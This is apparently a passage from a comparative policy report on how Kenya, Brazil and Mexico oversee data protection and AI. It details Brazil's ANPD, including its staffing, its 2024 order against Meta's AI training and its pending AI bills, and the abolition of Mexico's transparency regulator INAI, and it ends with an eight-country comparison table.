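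Even if the Senate prefers two commissioners, they could reduce their overlap by delegating powers. The Data Protection Act lets the Data Commissioner delegate any power to another regulator created by an Act of Parliament, and the Bill would let the AI Commissioner do the same. For example, the two could agree that the ODPC would handle every complaint about personal data and tell the AI Commissioner about any pattern that suggested a faulty model. But delegation is voluntary, so it would work least well when both commissioners wanted the same case or neither did.

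After its first reading, the Bill still had to pass both houses, and it will lapse if Parliament does not pass it before the August 2027 general election. CIPIT notes that an earlier bill, the Robotics and AI Society Bill, failed to progress. Meanwhile, responsibility for AI falls mainly on Sitienei at the ODPC. She has worked at the Communications Authority, which should help when a case involves both offices.

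## Brazil: a data protection authority asked to coordinate AI

Kenya is considering an AI commissioner alongside its data regulator, whereas Brazil's government wants to give much of the work of overseeing AI to its existing data regulator, the ANPD. The ANPD began as the National Data Protection Authority and became the National Data Protection Agency in 2025, keeping its initials. In 2024, days after a new Meta policy took effect, it stopped the company from training AI on Brazilians' data. Its ordinary cases take far longer, and after six years it still relies on borrowed and temporary staff.

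### Three legal forms in six years

Congress included the authority in the General Data Protection Law of 2018 (LGPD), but President Michel Temer vetoed those clauses because Brazil's constitution lets only the president propose bills that organise federal executive bodies. In December 2018 Temer created the authority by provisional measure, which has the force of law immediately but lapses unless Congress approves it. The ANPD did not open until November 2020, when President Jair Bolsonaro appointed its first head, Waldemar Ortunho, a colonel in the army reserve.

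The ANPD's *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026) describes how the agency's legal form has changed since then. The staff figures come from ANPD slides from December 2025 and from *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD* (Queiroz, 2026), a journalist's summary of the agency's six-year review.

| Legal form | Money and administration | People | Main decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of the Presidency, from November 2020 | The Presidency supplied both | 50 in 2021 | Guidance and rules, no penalties |
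| Autonomous body, from June 2022 | Its own in law, but it used the Presidency's services and later the justice ministry's | 218 in September 2025, counting contractors and interns | Nine decisions in penalty cases, and the order against Meta |
| Regulatory agency, from September 2025 | Its own, with financial autonomy | 412 in October 2026 | A large fine on TikTok |

The law protected the ANPD's decisions before it protected its funding. While it was still a unit of the Presidency, the authority needed nobody's approval for its rulings, and the president could dismiss a director only after a final court conviction or a disciplinary process. But it had 36 management posts and no staff of its own, so everyone was on loan from other institutions. The government had created it without increasing spending, as Souza (2024) points out in a student thesis on the ANPD's staffing.

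The ANPD became an autonomous body in 2022, which separated it from the Presidency in law but changed its daily work much less, because the Presidency continued to provide contracts and equipment. Its conversion to an agency went further. Five directors run the agency, and those appointed under the new rules serve five years instead of four. Law 15.352 of February 2026 made the conversion permanent and created 200 posts for career data protection specialists.

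Nobody had filled those posts by October 2026. Of the 412 people then working at the ANPD, 188 were on loan, 171 were temporary, and 40 belonged to careers managed by other parts of the government. The government had authorised the temporary hires in 2024, when it allowed the ANPD to recruit 213 people for up to five years. Agency status therefore explains less of the growth than the timing suggests.

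The agency's annual report mentions a larger budget without giving the total. In 2025 the ANPD carried out only 48% of its purchasing plan by value, against a target of 80%, so it had problems besides a shortage of money. Pay is also a problem. In December 2026 the agency opened the job of running its security incident unit to people outside the civil service, at 14,420 reais a month (about 2,700 dollars). That is about half the benchmark for a private-sector information security manager (Queiroz, 2026, *ANPD abre ao mercado comando da área que investiga vazamentos de dados*).

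### Many events, few finished cases

In 2025 the ANPD exceeded its outreach targets, holding nine institutional events instead of the planned two and carrying out 106 activities with partners against a target of 24. That year it published neither of the two regulations it had planned and finished no penalty cases. Staff can organise a conference in a few weeks, but a penalty case requires investigators and lawyers who stay for years, and more than a quarter of the staff left in 2025.

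The ANPD took an average of 474 days to decide the three penalty cases it closed in 2023 and 609 days for the six it closed in 2024, against a baseline of 288 days. Between July 2023 and June 2025, it received 9,629 complaints and petitions and 723 reports of security incidents, and opened three penalty cases.

Queiroz calculates that 28 of the 36 penalty cases since 2020 (78%) are unfinished. This makes the agency look slower than it is. The annual report's figures imply that the agency had opened only about ten cases by the end of 2024, so most of the 28 are less than two years old. Unlike the six-year review, the annual report also counts first decisions that organisations can still appeal, which may be why it has nine closed cases by 2024 and the review only eight by October 2026.

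Twenty-one of the 36 cases came from one exercise. The agency asked 56 public bodies and companies whether they had appointed a data protection officer and set up a way for people to contact them. Twenty-seven corrected every problem without a penalty, eight received warnings, and the agency opened penalty cases against the 21 that did not answer. An AI authority could send similar inquiries to find out which hospitals use a given model.

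The early decisions are also some evidence that the ANPD is independent in practice. According to the *Relatório das decisões da Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD)* by the Brazilian law firm TozziniFreire, the nine decisions of 2023 and 2024 concerned seven public bodies, including the health ministry and the social security institute, and one company. Eight of the nine ended in sanctions, but the LGPD does not allow the ANPD to fine public bodies, so it relied on measures such as warnings and publicizing the violations. Ortunho, a Bolsonaro appointee, also served his full six-year term, nearly four years of it under Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva.

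Rodrigues and Carrara (2026), in *ANPD como agência reguladora marca amadurecimento da proteção de dados*, expect agency status to increase the ANPD's capacity to inspect. Puchta (2026), in *Além das multas*, argues that the ANPD's strength depends on its administrative structure, on citizens who know their rights, and on technical skill in information security. The record supports Puchta, since changing the ANPD's legal form can't give it investigators who understand how a hospital's network failed.

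### Children online: new posts and a longer queue

On 17 September 2025 Lula signed ECA Digital, a law to protect children on digital services, with rules on age checks, parental supervision, games and advertising. On the same day, a decree made the ANPD responsible for enforcing the law, and a provisional measure turned the ANPD into a regulatory agency. Congress approved a version of that measure as Law 15.352. The ANPD therefore gained its career posts together with the children's mandate, and in March 2026 Presidência da República's *Decreto nº 12.881* (2026) transferred 66 management posts to it from another ministry.

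The new work displaced some of the old. The ANPD added the protection of children to its 2025–26 rule-making agenda, which originally had 16 topics, and postponed one inspection project on age checks to its next plan. By October 2026, two of the 19 initiatives on the agenda were complete or closed. Rules on AI, biometric data, anonymisation and the sharing of personal data between government offices were unfinished.

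However, ten of the original 16 topics were left over from the previous agenda, and the ANPD had the children's mandate for only the last three and a half months of 2025, during which it published no regulations. The mandate lengthened an agenda that was already moving slowly, but without it the agency would probably have had fewer people to do the work.

The agency's best-known result for children came under the older law, the LGPD. In August 2026 it fined TikTok's owner, ByteDance, 153.7 million reais (about 28 million dollars at late-2025 rates) for five violations (ANPD, 2026). TikTok had processed children's data without a valid legal basis, whether or not the children had accounts. The ANPD ordered it to delete the data, and ByteDance agreed to a compliance plan that includes stricter default privacy for users under 16 and no advertising in Brazil to people without accounts. The company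 could appeal to the ANPD's board. The authority's first fine, in 2023, was 14,400 reais, against a small telemarketing company.

The mandate has also brought the agency political enemies. In a September 2026 interview with the journalist Rayssa Motta, *Presidente da ANPD rebate ataques por ‘superpoderes’ e defende cerco às redes* (2026), Ortunho answered accusations of "superpowers" and censorship and described the ANPD as an organ of the state. If the agency takes on AI, it will still face this dispute. Congress could also repeal its legal protections, as Mexico's Congress did when it abolished that country's regulator.

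### Six days to stop Meta

The ANPD's most important decision on AI came in 2024, before it became an agency. Meta's new privacy policy took effect in Brazil on 26 June and let the company train generative AI on people's public posts on its platforms. On 2 July the ANPD ordered Meta to stop applying the policy to AI training or pay a fine of 50,000 reais (about 9,000 dollars) for each day it failed to comply.

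Its tool was a preventive measure, which Brazilian administrative law lets an authority impose without first hearing the company if the risk is imminent. The ANPD gave four preliminary reasons:

1. Meta relied on its "legitimate interest" in using the data, a legal basis that looked inadequate for this purpose.
2. Meta had not explained the change clearly to users.
3. People who wanted to object faced excessive obstacles.
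4. Meta was processing children's data without proper safeguards.

Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider. The authority refused but gave the company five more working days to prove it had complied. In mid-July Meta suspended its generative AI tools in Brazil. On 30 August the ANPD lifted the order after accepting a compliance plan. Meta agreed to notify users by email and in its apps, to offer a simpler objection form that people without accounts could also use, and to leave out the data of users under 18 until the authority reached a final decision.

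The order lasted about two months and changed how Meta treated people in Brazil. But it didn't settle whether a company may rely on legitimate interest to train AI, and users still have to object if they want their posts left out. A small authority obtained these terms from a very large company because it could impose the order before arguing the case. The daily fine was trivial for Meta, so the prospect of a long ban in one of its biggest markets probably mattered more.

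This power would work well in the surname example. Because the faulty model mishandles personal data, the ANPD could order the bank to stop using it within days and investigate later. Like other data protection authorities, the ANPD could do little about harms that involve no personal data.

Two years later, in January 2026, the ANPD, the justice ministry's consumer secretariat and federal prosecutors issued joint recommendations to the social network X after users had prompted its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real people. The recommendations were meant to prevent this. In February the three authorities judged X's response insufficient and demanded immediate action. The ANPD could invoke the data law, the secretariat could invoke consumer law, and the prosecutors could sue. They did not need a new coordinating body, perhaps because they agreed about the harm.

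### The executive's bill, clause by clause

The constitutional rule that led to Temer's veto in 2018 also affects AI legislation. In 2023 the Senate began work on a general AI bill, PL 2338, which assigns duties to the ANPD and other federal bodies. To avoid the same objection, Lula sent Congress a companion bill in December 2025 that sets up the National System for the Development, Regulation and Governance of AI (SIA). Marques Junior (2025), who submitted the companion bill to the Brazilian Bar Institute's AI commission for an opinion, notes that it changes provisions of PL 2338.

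Under Article 1, the SIA would consist of a council, the ANPD, two advisory committees, the sector regulators, and the bodies that carry out AI policy. One committee would represent civil society and business, including people affected by AI, and the other would consist of experts independent of the companies. The executive would decide by decree who sits on the committees and which regulators belong to the system.

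Under Article 2, the heads of up to five ministries and of the ANPD would form the Brazilian Council for AI, the system's highest body. The council would approve strategic guidelines for regulation, which the ANPD and the sector regulators would implement. It could also require those bodies to review whether the list of high-risk uses is up to date. It would have to consult the system's other members before issuing guidelines, but their advice would not bind it. It would also promote investment, research and jobs.

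Under Articles 5 and 6, the ANPD would write binding general rules, including on what companies must disclose about their AI, how they assess its impact, and how they report serious incidents. It could sign agreements with sector regulators about who does what. Where an activity has no sector regulator, the ANPD would have full power to make rules, inspect and punish.

**Sector regulators (Articles 7 to 9 and 12).** Existing regulators would keep power over AI in their own industries. They could audit high-risk systems, reclassify them, punish breaches and add new uses to the high-risk list. They could also make companies appoint a qualified technical supervisor for a high-risk system and could relax or waive duties, subject to the council's guidelines.

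Under Articles 10 and 11, the ANPD and the sector regulators could investigate jointly. All members of the system would have to immediately tell Cade, the competition authority, about any findings that might be relevant to its work.

A TozziniFreire client note calls the ANPD the system's coordinating entity, but the bill describes it only as the "designated authority" and gives the coordinating role to the council. The ANPD's head would hold one seat on the council, and ministers could hold up to five. The council couldn't decide individual cases, but its guidelines would shape the rules the ANPD writes. If the ministries for industry and science sat on the council, the ANPD would take direction from people whose job includes attracting AI companies.

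The surname example shows a gap in incident reporting. The ANPD would design the reporting procedure, but each sector regulator would receive the records for its own industry, so the bank's record would go to the central bank and the hospital's to a health regulator. The bill does not require the regulators to pass these records on to the ANPD, although they would have to alert Cade at once if they noticed a possible cartel. The ANPD could try to close the gap by requiring, in its procedure, that it also receive a copy. Malaysia's cybersecurity law avoids the gap by requiring a double report.

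The tax office would be even harder to oversee. The bill lets the ANPD ask for details about high-risk systems in public bodies and issue recommendations. The ANPD's stronger powers apply to activities without a sector regulator, which might include tax collection, but a ministry could dispute that reading.

The council could also set priorities, but nobody would have the express power to settle disputes. If the central bank and the ANPD disagreed about whether a lending model was safe, they could negotiate or wait for a new guideline. Brazil would reach the eighth step on Metcalfe's scale, central priorities, without securing the sixth, arbitration.

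Developers of general-purpose models would probably come under the ANPD, since no existing regulator supervises them. Supervising them would be its hardest job. The bill allows the government to support infrastructure for evaluating the safety of models, but does not create an AI safety institute or require anyone to test models.

### How the Senate's bill differs

The Senate passed PL 2338 unanimously on 10 December 2024. The executive's bill deals almost entirely with institutions and leaves most duties, rights and penalties to PL 2338, so neither bill would work well without the other.

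| | PL 2338, as the Senate passed it | Executive's bill of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Banned and high-risk uses, rights for people affected, duties for companies, fines of up to 50 million reais or 2% of revenue | Who regulates, and how they cooperate |
| Top of the system | The ANPD as coordinator | A council of up to five ministers and the ANPD's head |
| CRIA | A council in which regulators cooperate with one another and with civil society | An advisory committee of civil society and business, with the same initials |
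| Sector regulators | Keep their powers, under common general rules | The same, with guidelines from the council as well |
| Activities without a regulator | The ANPD | The ANPD |

The Senate would have an independent regulator coordinate its peers, and the executive's main change would be to put ministers above it. The executive has a reasonable case, because a minister can bring other ministries into line more easily than an agency with mostly temporary or borrowed staff can. But the agency stopped Meta in six days without asking any minister, and a council that issues guidelines on regulation could make it more cautious.

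Sector regulators objected to the Senate's approach on different grounds. During the debate, some at Anatel, the telecoms regulator, argued that their agency was better suited to oversee AI because it already had the staff, technical experience and offices across the country. Anatel was much larger than the ANPD, but it also had no special knowledge of lending or medicine. Both bills address the sector regulators' worry about losing powers, but they lead to many separate rulebooks.

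Digital rights groups generally supported the ANPD as coordinator but criticized the content of the Senate's bill. They complained that senators had removed social media recommendation algorithms from the high-risk list, and that the ban on live facial recognition by the police had broad exceptions. Industry groups wanted lighter duties. These disputes concern what the law should forbid, and a better institutional design would not resolve them.

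### A vote that kept moving

Hugo Motta, president of the Chamber of Deputies, and Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the bill's rapporteur, agreed that Ribeiro would present a final text on 19 May 2026 and that the full Chamber would vote on 27 May. The Chamber missed both dates. In June, while Ribeiro was still writing, Motta made a vote depend on agreement with the Senate, as Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* reports. By mid-July, the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

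TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) attributes the delay to political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the electoral calendar. It adds that the executive's bill complicated matters. The government had sent the bill to remove a legal weakness, but deputies then had two texts to reconcile. Copyright was another difficulty. At a debate in August, specialists and government representatives wanted the law to protect journalism and authors' rights without blocking innovation, according to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026).

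The Chamber had meanwhile attached 37 other bills to PL 2338 (Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). In June the Chamber's science and technology committee separately approved a bill that would give consumers a right to human review of automated decisions (TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA*, 2026). The same committee approved another that would apply data protection rules to the data AI systems use (Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial*). No vote by the full Chamber on PL 2338 had been reported by early December 2026.

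### What regulators did in the meantime

Three companies are testing AI products in a sandbox that the ANPD runs with researchers from the University of São Paulo. The products are a medical assistant, a system that manages railways in real time, and a tool that protects AI agents from attack. The first cycle began in March 2026, and the project was due to run until December. By July, its main findings were about the companies' emerging governance practices and their communication with the university. Because all three companies volunteered, the agency cannot learn from them how careless companies behave, but its staff can learn how to examine a model.

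The ANPD is also building an AI centre to train specialists and provide computing capacity (Lobato, 2026, *ANPD terá centro de IA e reforça estrutura para fiscalizar novas tecnologias*). For now, it gets some of its expertise from outside consultants. Through a United Nations Development Programme project, it hired five at 82,847 reais each (about 15,000 dollars) for studies on subjects that include AI (Queiroz, 2026, *ANPD paga R$ 82,8 mil por consultoria*).

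Sector regulators wrote their own rules. Since August 2026 the Federal Council of Medicine has required hospitals and clinics that develop or hire AI systems to set up internal governance. Its rules leave the final decision to the doctor and forbid AI from giving diagnoses directly to patients. In the surname example, the doctor would therefore be responsible for a decision based on a summary that showed the wrong patient's allergies, even though only the developer could correct the model. Anatel requires telecoms companies to follow eight AI principles, including non-discrimination and transparency, and the securities commission has set up a technology division that will write AI guidelines.

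These rules came quickly because each regulator used powers it already had. None of the rules requires a hospital and a telecoms company to describe the same fault in the same way. The regulators began work before any central body had set a common minimum, so the ANPD might later have to persuade them to rewrite their rules.

The ANPD's power over AI in government is being tested in the state of Paraná, whose public schools use facial recognition. *Paraná pode ser punido pela ANPD em meio à privatização da Celepar* (Queiroz, 2026) reports that the agency's inspectors found an inadequate legal basis, weak evidence that the systems were secure, and no evidence that they helped pupils. The inspectors also accused the state education department of obstructing the inspection. By early December 2026 the state faced possible punishment. The ANPD, which would have to decide, had an interim president,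 Iagê Zendron Miola, because Ortunho's term had ended in November.

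## Mexico: the abolition of an independent regulator

Mexico put its regulator's independence into the constitution in 2014 and abolished the regulator ten years later, whereas Brazil strengthened its data protection authority step by step over six years. Mexico's National Institute for Transparency, Access to Information and Personal Data Protection (INAI) had the strongest formal independence of the eight cases. It decided appeals when public offices refused requests for information, and it enforced the personal data laws against companies and federal bodies.

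### Independence in the constitution

The Senate appointed INAI's seven commissioners by a two-thirds vote for single seven-year terms, and the president could object to an appointment. Congress could remove commissioners only through impeachment. As IAPP explains, INAI controlled its own budget and operations, answered to no other branch of government, and could take constitutional disputes to the Supreme Court. Its rulings on access to information bound every branch and level of government. Public bodies could not appeal them, but the president's legal adviser could ask the Supreme Court to review a ruling on national security grounds.

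INAI was also independent in practice. *Lessons From the Dissolution of Mexico's Information Commission* (Michener, Nieto Morales and colleagues, 2025) describes its rulings in cases that embarrassed two rival governments. Under President Enrique Peña Nieto, the cases included a conflict of interest over a presidential mansion and a fraud that moved more than 340 million dollars through public universities. Under President Andrés Manuel López Obrador, INAI ordered the Presidency in 2022 to release contracts with well-connected businessmen.

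INAI also had money. It spent 1,033 million pesos in 2024 (about 56 million dollars), according to the accounts of Hacienda, the finance ministry. That was more than eight times the budget of Kenya's data commissioner, although INAI also had to run a freedom of information system. But its budget had fallen by more than 25% in real terms since 2018, when López Obrador took office.

### Four commissioners and no quorum

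INAI needed five commissioners to hold a valid session. As terms ended, the Senate failed to appoint replacements, and López Obrador objected to two people it did choose in March 2023. From 1 April only four commissioners remained, so INAI could not decide appeals.

INAI asked the Supreme Court to let the four commissioners rule on cases. Justice Loretta Ortiz refused in April, but INAI appealed, and in August a chamber of the court ruled in its favour by three votes to one. By then more than 8,000 cases were waiting. According to Mexico News Daily's *Supreme Court revives transparency agency after months of inactivity*, the court reasoned that the constitution and the transparency law were designed to avoid long vacancies, so the Senate's inaction could not be allowed to paralyse the institute or deprive people of their rights to information and data protection. The permission would lapse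 once the Senate appointed another commissioner.

Although the constitution protected each commissioner from dismissal, the government's allies could stop the institute's work for nearly five months by leaving seats vacant, without changing a law. Lawmakers can easily guard against this by letting commissioners stay until their successors arrive, or by setting the quorum as a share of the filled seats. An AI regulator run by a commission would need one of these rules even more, because it might have to suspend a dangerous system within days.

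The government also bypassed INAI. In early 2023 López Obrador classified all data on infrastructure projects worth more than 36.8 billion dollars as a matter of national security. According to Michener and colleagues, the administration later told federal agencies to delay or ignore information requests, and cabinet ministries' response rate collapsed in early 2024.

### Seven bodies in one reform

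López Obrador said in January 2021 that he intended to move INAI and other autonomous bodies into ministries, but the plan failed. In the 2024 elections, his coalition won 73% of the seats in the lower house with about 55% of the vote. The Senate approved the abolition on 28 November 2024, after his successor and ally, Claudia Sheinbaum, had become president.

The constitutional amendments took effect on 21 December, according to International IDEA's *Transparency watchdog and other autonomous bodies are abolished* (2024). They also abolished six other bodies, which covered competition, telecoms, electricity, hydrocarbons, education and the evaluation of social policy. The government argued that the reform would simplify the bureaucracy, remove duplication, and reduce costs and corruption.

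Its argument about cost has some support. In June 2026 the Anti-Corruption and Good Government ministry, which took over INAI's main functions, said that the new transparency body was running on 52% of INAI's budget and had saved 1,000 million pesos over two years (Canchola (2026), in *Anticorrupción presume ahorros con nuevo organismo de transparencia*). These figures are consistent, since 48% of INAI's last budget is about 527 million pesos a year. But Congress, the courts and other institutions now do part of INAI's old work at their own expense, and the saving is tiny compared with a federal budget of about 9 trillion pesos.

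The accusation of corruption also had some basis. INAI's advisory board had warned about redundant posts and urged it to recruit on merit, because commissioners were handing out jobs for political advantage. Senior officials were caught up in scandals in 2023 and 2024. Sheinbaum repeated the accusation in August 2026 while presenting a new transparency decree (Martínez 2026, *INAI no era la mejor institución*). INAI's last president, Adrián Alcalá Méndez, rejected it and said the institute had closed for administrative reasons (Mendoza 2026, *Adrián Alcalá Méndez rechaza acusaciones de corrupción en el INAI*). Even if the charge is true, the government could have made INAI hire by competition without abolishing it.

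### From 33 authorities to more than 270

The argument about duplication is the weakest, because the reform increased the number of authorities. Mexico previously had 33, counting INAI and one commission in each of the 31 states and Mexico City. Salvatierra and Guevara (2026), in *El nuevo modelo de acceso a la información pública en México*, a guide from the research centre Fundar, count more than 270 under the law of March 2025.

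A new unit of the Anti-Corruption ministry, Transparencia para el Pueblo ("Transparency for the People"), hears appeals against federal ministries and agencies. Appeals against Congress go to the comptrollers of its two chambers, and appeals against the courts go to the judiciary's disciplinary body. The National Electoral Institute hears appeals against political parties, and labour authorities hear those against trade unions. The states are setting up similar offices. Someone who cannot get an answer must work out which office to appeal to.

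The new authorities are also less independent. A single official now makes decisions that commissioners used to debate and vote on in public. The president chooses the head of Transparencia para el Pueblo, and the other branches each choose the officials who review that branch's refusals. Michener and colleagues add that the army and the National Guard have considerable freedom to manage their own transparency duties.

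The ministry also chairs a national council that sets policy on access to information, so Mexico has moved from an independent regulator towards a coordinating ministry. Salvatierra and Guevara see some benefits in this. The council includes the digital agency, which was not part of the old system, and keeps a seat for the national archive. Prosecutors had sometimes resisted INAI's orders to open historical files, which the guide attributes partly to the lack of a shared approach. The new law also lengthens the list of information that public bodies must publish without a request.

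The law suspended appeals for 90 days during the handover. Transparencia para el Pueblo opened on 12 May 2025 and issued its first decisions on 3 June. Several states took much longer to complete the handover. The State of Mexico's commission closed in October 2026 and left about 2,500 cases for its successors, according to Quadratín Edomex's *Deja desaparición del Infoem 2,500 solicitudes pendientes* (2026).

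### Access to information, before and after

INAI received 17,909 appeals between 1 January and 23 October 2024, some of them about personal data. NotiPress reports that it resolved appeals in 23 days on average, against a legal limit of 40. Michener and colleagues report that applicants won about three in four appeals nationwide under the old system. Since the change, they have won only 2.4%, according to a group of investigative journalists cited in Sustaita's *Tribunal obliga a LitioMx a transparentar información que clasificó como reservada* (2026).

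The two rates may not count the same things, and the journalists' group campaigns for access. Still, a fall from about 75% to 2.4% is hard to explain by differences in definition alone. Appeals in Congress provide a partial check on these figures. El Universal's *Sin Inai, el Congreso batea a ciudadanos en transparencia* (2026) found that between June 2025 and July 2026 congressional comptrollers handled 275 appeals, ordered one answer changed and completely overturned none. In 25 Senate cases, however, the comptroller closed the appeal because the chamber had since added to its answer, so some of those applicants may have received what they wanted.

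The widest comparison is in *El rediseño y la judicialización del derecho de acceso a la información* (2026) by ARTICLE 19, a freedom of expression organisation. It uses figures from the national platform for requests to compare the eight months before April 2025 with the eight months after. The table combines its data with the other figures.

| Access to information | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
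| Bodies that decide appeals | 33 | More than 270 |
| Legal grounds for secrecy | 13 | 17 |
| Requests in eight months | 582,415 | 451,082 |
| Requests that authorities refused as secret | 0.36% | 0.40% |
| Appeals in eight months | 31,416 | 14,319 |
| Appeals dismissed without a ruling on the merits | 2,311 (7%) | 1,560 (11%) |
| Appeals that applicants won | About 75% | 2.4% |

Requests fell by 23%. ARTICLE 19 suggests the closure discouraged people from filing them, though it says more research is needed to confirm this. The fall in appeals is harder to interpret because the law suspended them for part of the second period. The platform also contains errors, including a leftover test category, and it gives two different totals for appeals in each period.

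Some of the figures do not support the organisation's case. It reports that the share of requests dismissed rose from 1.29% to 3.62%, but only the second figure includes requests dismissed because the applicant did not reply to a query. Counted the same way, the share fell slightly, from 4.07% to 3.62%. The report also gives 3,573 dismissed appeals for the second period, but authorities had dismissed only 1,560 of these. The share of requests refused as secret hardly changed despite the four new grounds, which include harm to the "interest of the State".

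Applicants can still use the courts to get around the new authorities. Primera Plana Digital, a news outlet in Sonora, spent four months in litigation with the state lithium company, LitioMx, which had classified its exploration records until 2031 on national security grounds. The company had to release 401 pages, which showed that it had spent nothing directly on exploration or production in 2025. Few ordinary applicants could do the same, because a court case usually needs a lawyer. An appeal to INAI was free, and its staff had to correct defects in badly written complaints. ARTICLE 19 filed its own challenge to the new law in May 2025. A judge accepted the case and then suspended it, and there was still no judgment in April 2026.

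Independence did not guarantee good results, however. San Luis Potosí's state commission, which still existed in October 2026, was dismissing eight in ten appeals, according to Pulso Diario San Luis' *Desecha CEGAIP ocho de cada diez recursos de revisión* (2026). How the old and new systems compare therefore depends partly on which commission a person would have dealt with.

### Data protection, before and after

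The Anti-Corruption ministry enforces the personal data law itself rather than delegating this to Transparencia para el Pueblo. The 2025 law on data held by companies keeps almost all the principles, rights and penalties of the 2010 law it replaced. Because the rules stayed nearly the same, a change in enforcement would be good evidence about the regulator.

There is little evidence of enforcement by either INAI or the ministry. In August 2026 the minister, Raquel Buenrostro, said that INAI had never fined a company, that it had shelved unfinished cases until some of them expired, and that her ministry was investigating the officials responsible (Navarrete Lezama (2026), in *Indagan a ex funcionarios del INAI por omisiones*). Her claim about fines is hard to reconcile with the fine of about 2 million pesos that INAI's predecessor imposed on a pharmacy company in 2012 under the 2010 law. No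 total has come to light for either body's fines, so nobody outside the government can tell which has enforced the law better.

If Buenrostro is even partly right, INAI was not an active data protection regulator, despite its independence and large budget. It built its reputation by forcing governments to release documents. Its data protection work attracted less attention, so fewer people would have noticed if it was slow.

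Caseloads at the new authorities are small where records exist. The oversight office of the electoral institute (INE) had received seven appeals about personal data and 75 about access to information by 12 November 2025 (INE, 2025). A month later, INE reported that the office had closed its only pending data protection inspection. An office with so few cases will take a long time to build expertise, and more than 270 authorities cannot all employ someone who understands how an AI model handles patient records.

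In the surname example, the ministry would now deal with both the private bank and the tax office. It could order the bank to correct its records much as INAI could. Ordering the tax office to do so would be harder, because it belongs to the finance ministry and both ministers serve the same president. INAI's commissioners could rule against the tax office without risking their jobs.

The ministry might also not hear about the error in time. Early in 2025 a bill proposed making companies report security breaches to the ministry, which the main data law did not require. In October 2026 sellers were offering 12.9 million records, and *12.9 millones de datos están a la venta* (Ramírez, 2026) linked the risk to companies' poor supervision of outside suppliers. A hospital that buys an AI model from abroad has the same kind of problem supervising its supplier.

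### Defenders or votes?

Michener and colleagues argue that INAI was easy to abolish because it lacked roots in society and in the rest of the state. It had been created partly on the promise of reducing corruption, but it could not prosecute anyone. It exposed scandals that weak prosecutors seldom punished, so the public saw more corruption but no more justice. The share of Mexicans who trusted the courts to punish the guilty was 37.6% in 2004 and 35.6% in 2023.

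INAI also had few users. Nearly 6% of Mexicans had ever asked for public information by 2016, but only 3.6% by 2019, and journalists and campaigners made the most effective use of the system. INAI spent money on lavish annual conferences attended mostly by officials and experts. López Obrador called it an expensive club for the elite, and the charge was damaging because it was partly true.

The four people who wrote the paper know INAI first-hand. One sat on its advisory board, another was a commissioner in Mexico City, and INAI had paid for others to attend its conferences. These ties give them a reason to defend INAI, which makes their criticism of it more credible. They also concede that the simplest explanation, a hostile government with a huge majority, accounts for most of what happened.

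The timing supports that simpler explanation. López Obrador attacked INAI 111 times at his morning press conferences between December 2018 and June 2024, and he had wanted to absorb it since at least 2021. INAI's narrow base of users hardly changed in that time. It was abolished a few months after the governing coalition gained the two-thirds majority in Congress that a constitutional amendment requires.

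The reform abolished six other bodies along with INAI, which supports the same conclusion. Telecoms companies, energy investors and education researchers had different reasons to care about these bodies. A theory about INAI's conferences and its circle of experts cannot explain why the competition commission closed as well.

The electoral institute complicates this. Very large crowds marched in its defence in 2022 and 2023, and it still exists, which suggests that a popular body is harder to abolish, even for a government that can find the votes. However, Michener and colleagues say that López Obrador's administration gradually took it over, so public support may have preserved the institute but not its independence. They also think that INAI was abolished partly because it refused to give in.

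Constitutional status raises the number of votes needed to abolish a regulator. Once a government has those votes, only the risk of political backlash protects the regulator, and INAI's 3.6% was too small to create much risk. A regulator with a constituency might still have been abolished, but it would have had some bargaining power.

INAI began to build one late, through a programme adopted in 2018, about fifteen years after its predecessor opened. The programme taught poor communities to use information requests to solve practical problems. Residents of one neighbourhood in Nuevo León obtained mosquito spraying, and two women in prison in Jalisco got their sentences commuted after learning how to obtain their legal files. But the workshops had reached only 2,931 people by 2022, and the programme stopped in 2024.

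Data protection could have won INAI wider public support, since far more people have a bank account than ever ask to see a government contract. The president's attacks were mostly about transparency, cost and corruption, and there is little sign that the government wanted to end INAI's supervision of banks or shops. But because one institute did both jobs, data protection lost its independence along with the transparency work. A government that adds AI oversight to an existing regulator should therefore consider who already opposes that regulator.

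## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares eight bodies, each representing one country's approach, on the six tests. "Not published" means that no published figure has been found.

| Country, body and model | Legal authority | Money and staff | Independence | Coordination | Speed | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chile:** cybersecurity agency (lead agency) | Binding orders to ministries and companies; fines up to $2.8 million | $4.6 million; 44 staff | Answers to the president through a ministry | Must consult sector regulators; no arbiter | First alert due in 3 hours; response times not published | Kept its law and budget in 2026, under acting directors |
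| **Malaysia:** cybersecurity agency (lead agency with sector leads) | Binding directives, but prosecutors cannot charge a ministry | Not published | Almost none | The prime minister chairs the committee above it | Notice due at once; response times not published | Untested |
| **Nigeria:** data protection commission (independent regulator on paper) | Fines up to 2% of revenue; gave up its largest | 2024 budget reportedly zero; staff not published | Must follow the minister's directives | Acted separately from the competition commission against Meta | Not published | Untested |
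| **Indonesia:** communications ministry (coordinating ministry) | The law allows fines, but nobody can impose them | Not published | None | A senior minister stepped in after the 2024 attack | That took 11 days | The law outlasted a president; still no agency |
| **India:** AI group (task force) | None of its own | None of its own | The IT minister chairs it and can end it | Cannot overrule a ministry; meetings not published | Has no role in incidents | Untested |
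| **Kenya:** data commissioner (independent regulator) | Orders, compensation and fines up to $39,000 | $6.7 million; about 100 staff | Single six-year term; money comes through a ministry | No seat on the cybercrime committee in the 2018 law | Not published | First commissioner served a full term under two presidents |
| **Brazil:** data protection agency (independent regulator) | Stopped Meta's AI training; cannot fine public bodies | 412 people, mostly borrowed or temporary; budget not published | Fixed terms; has penalised public bodies | Acts jointly with other authorities; no arbiter | 6 days to stop Meta; 609 for an average penalty case in 2024 | Grew under two rival presidents |
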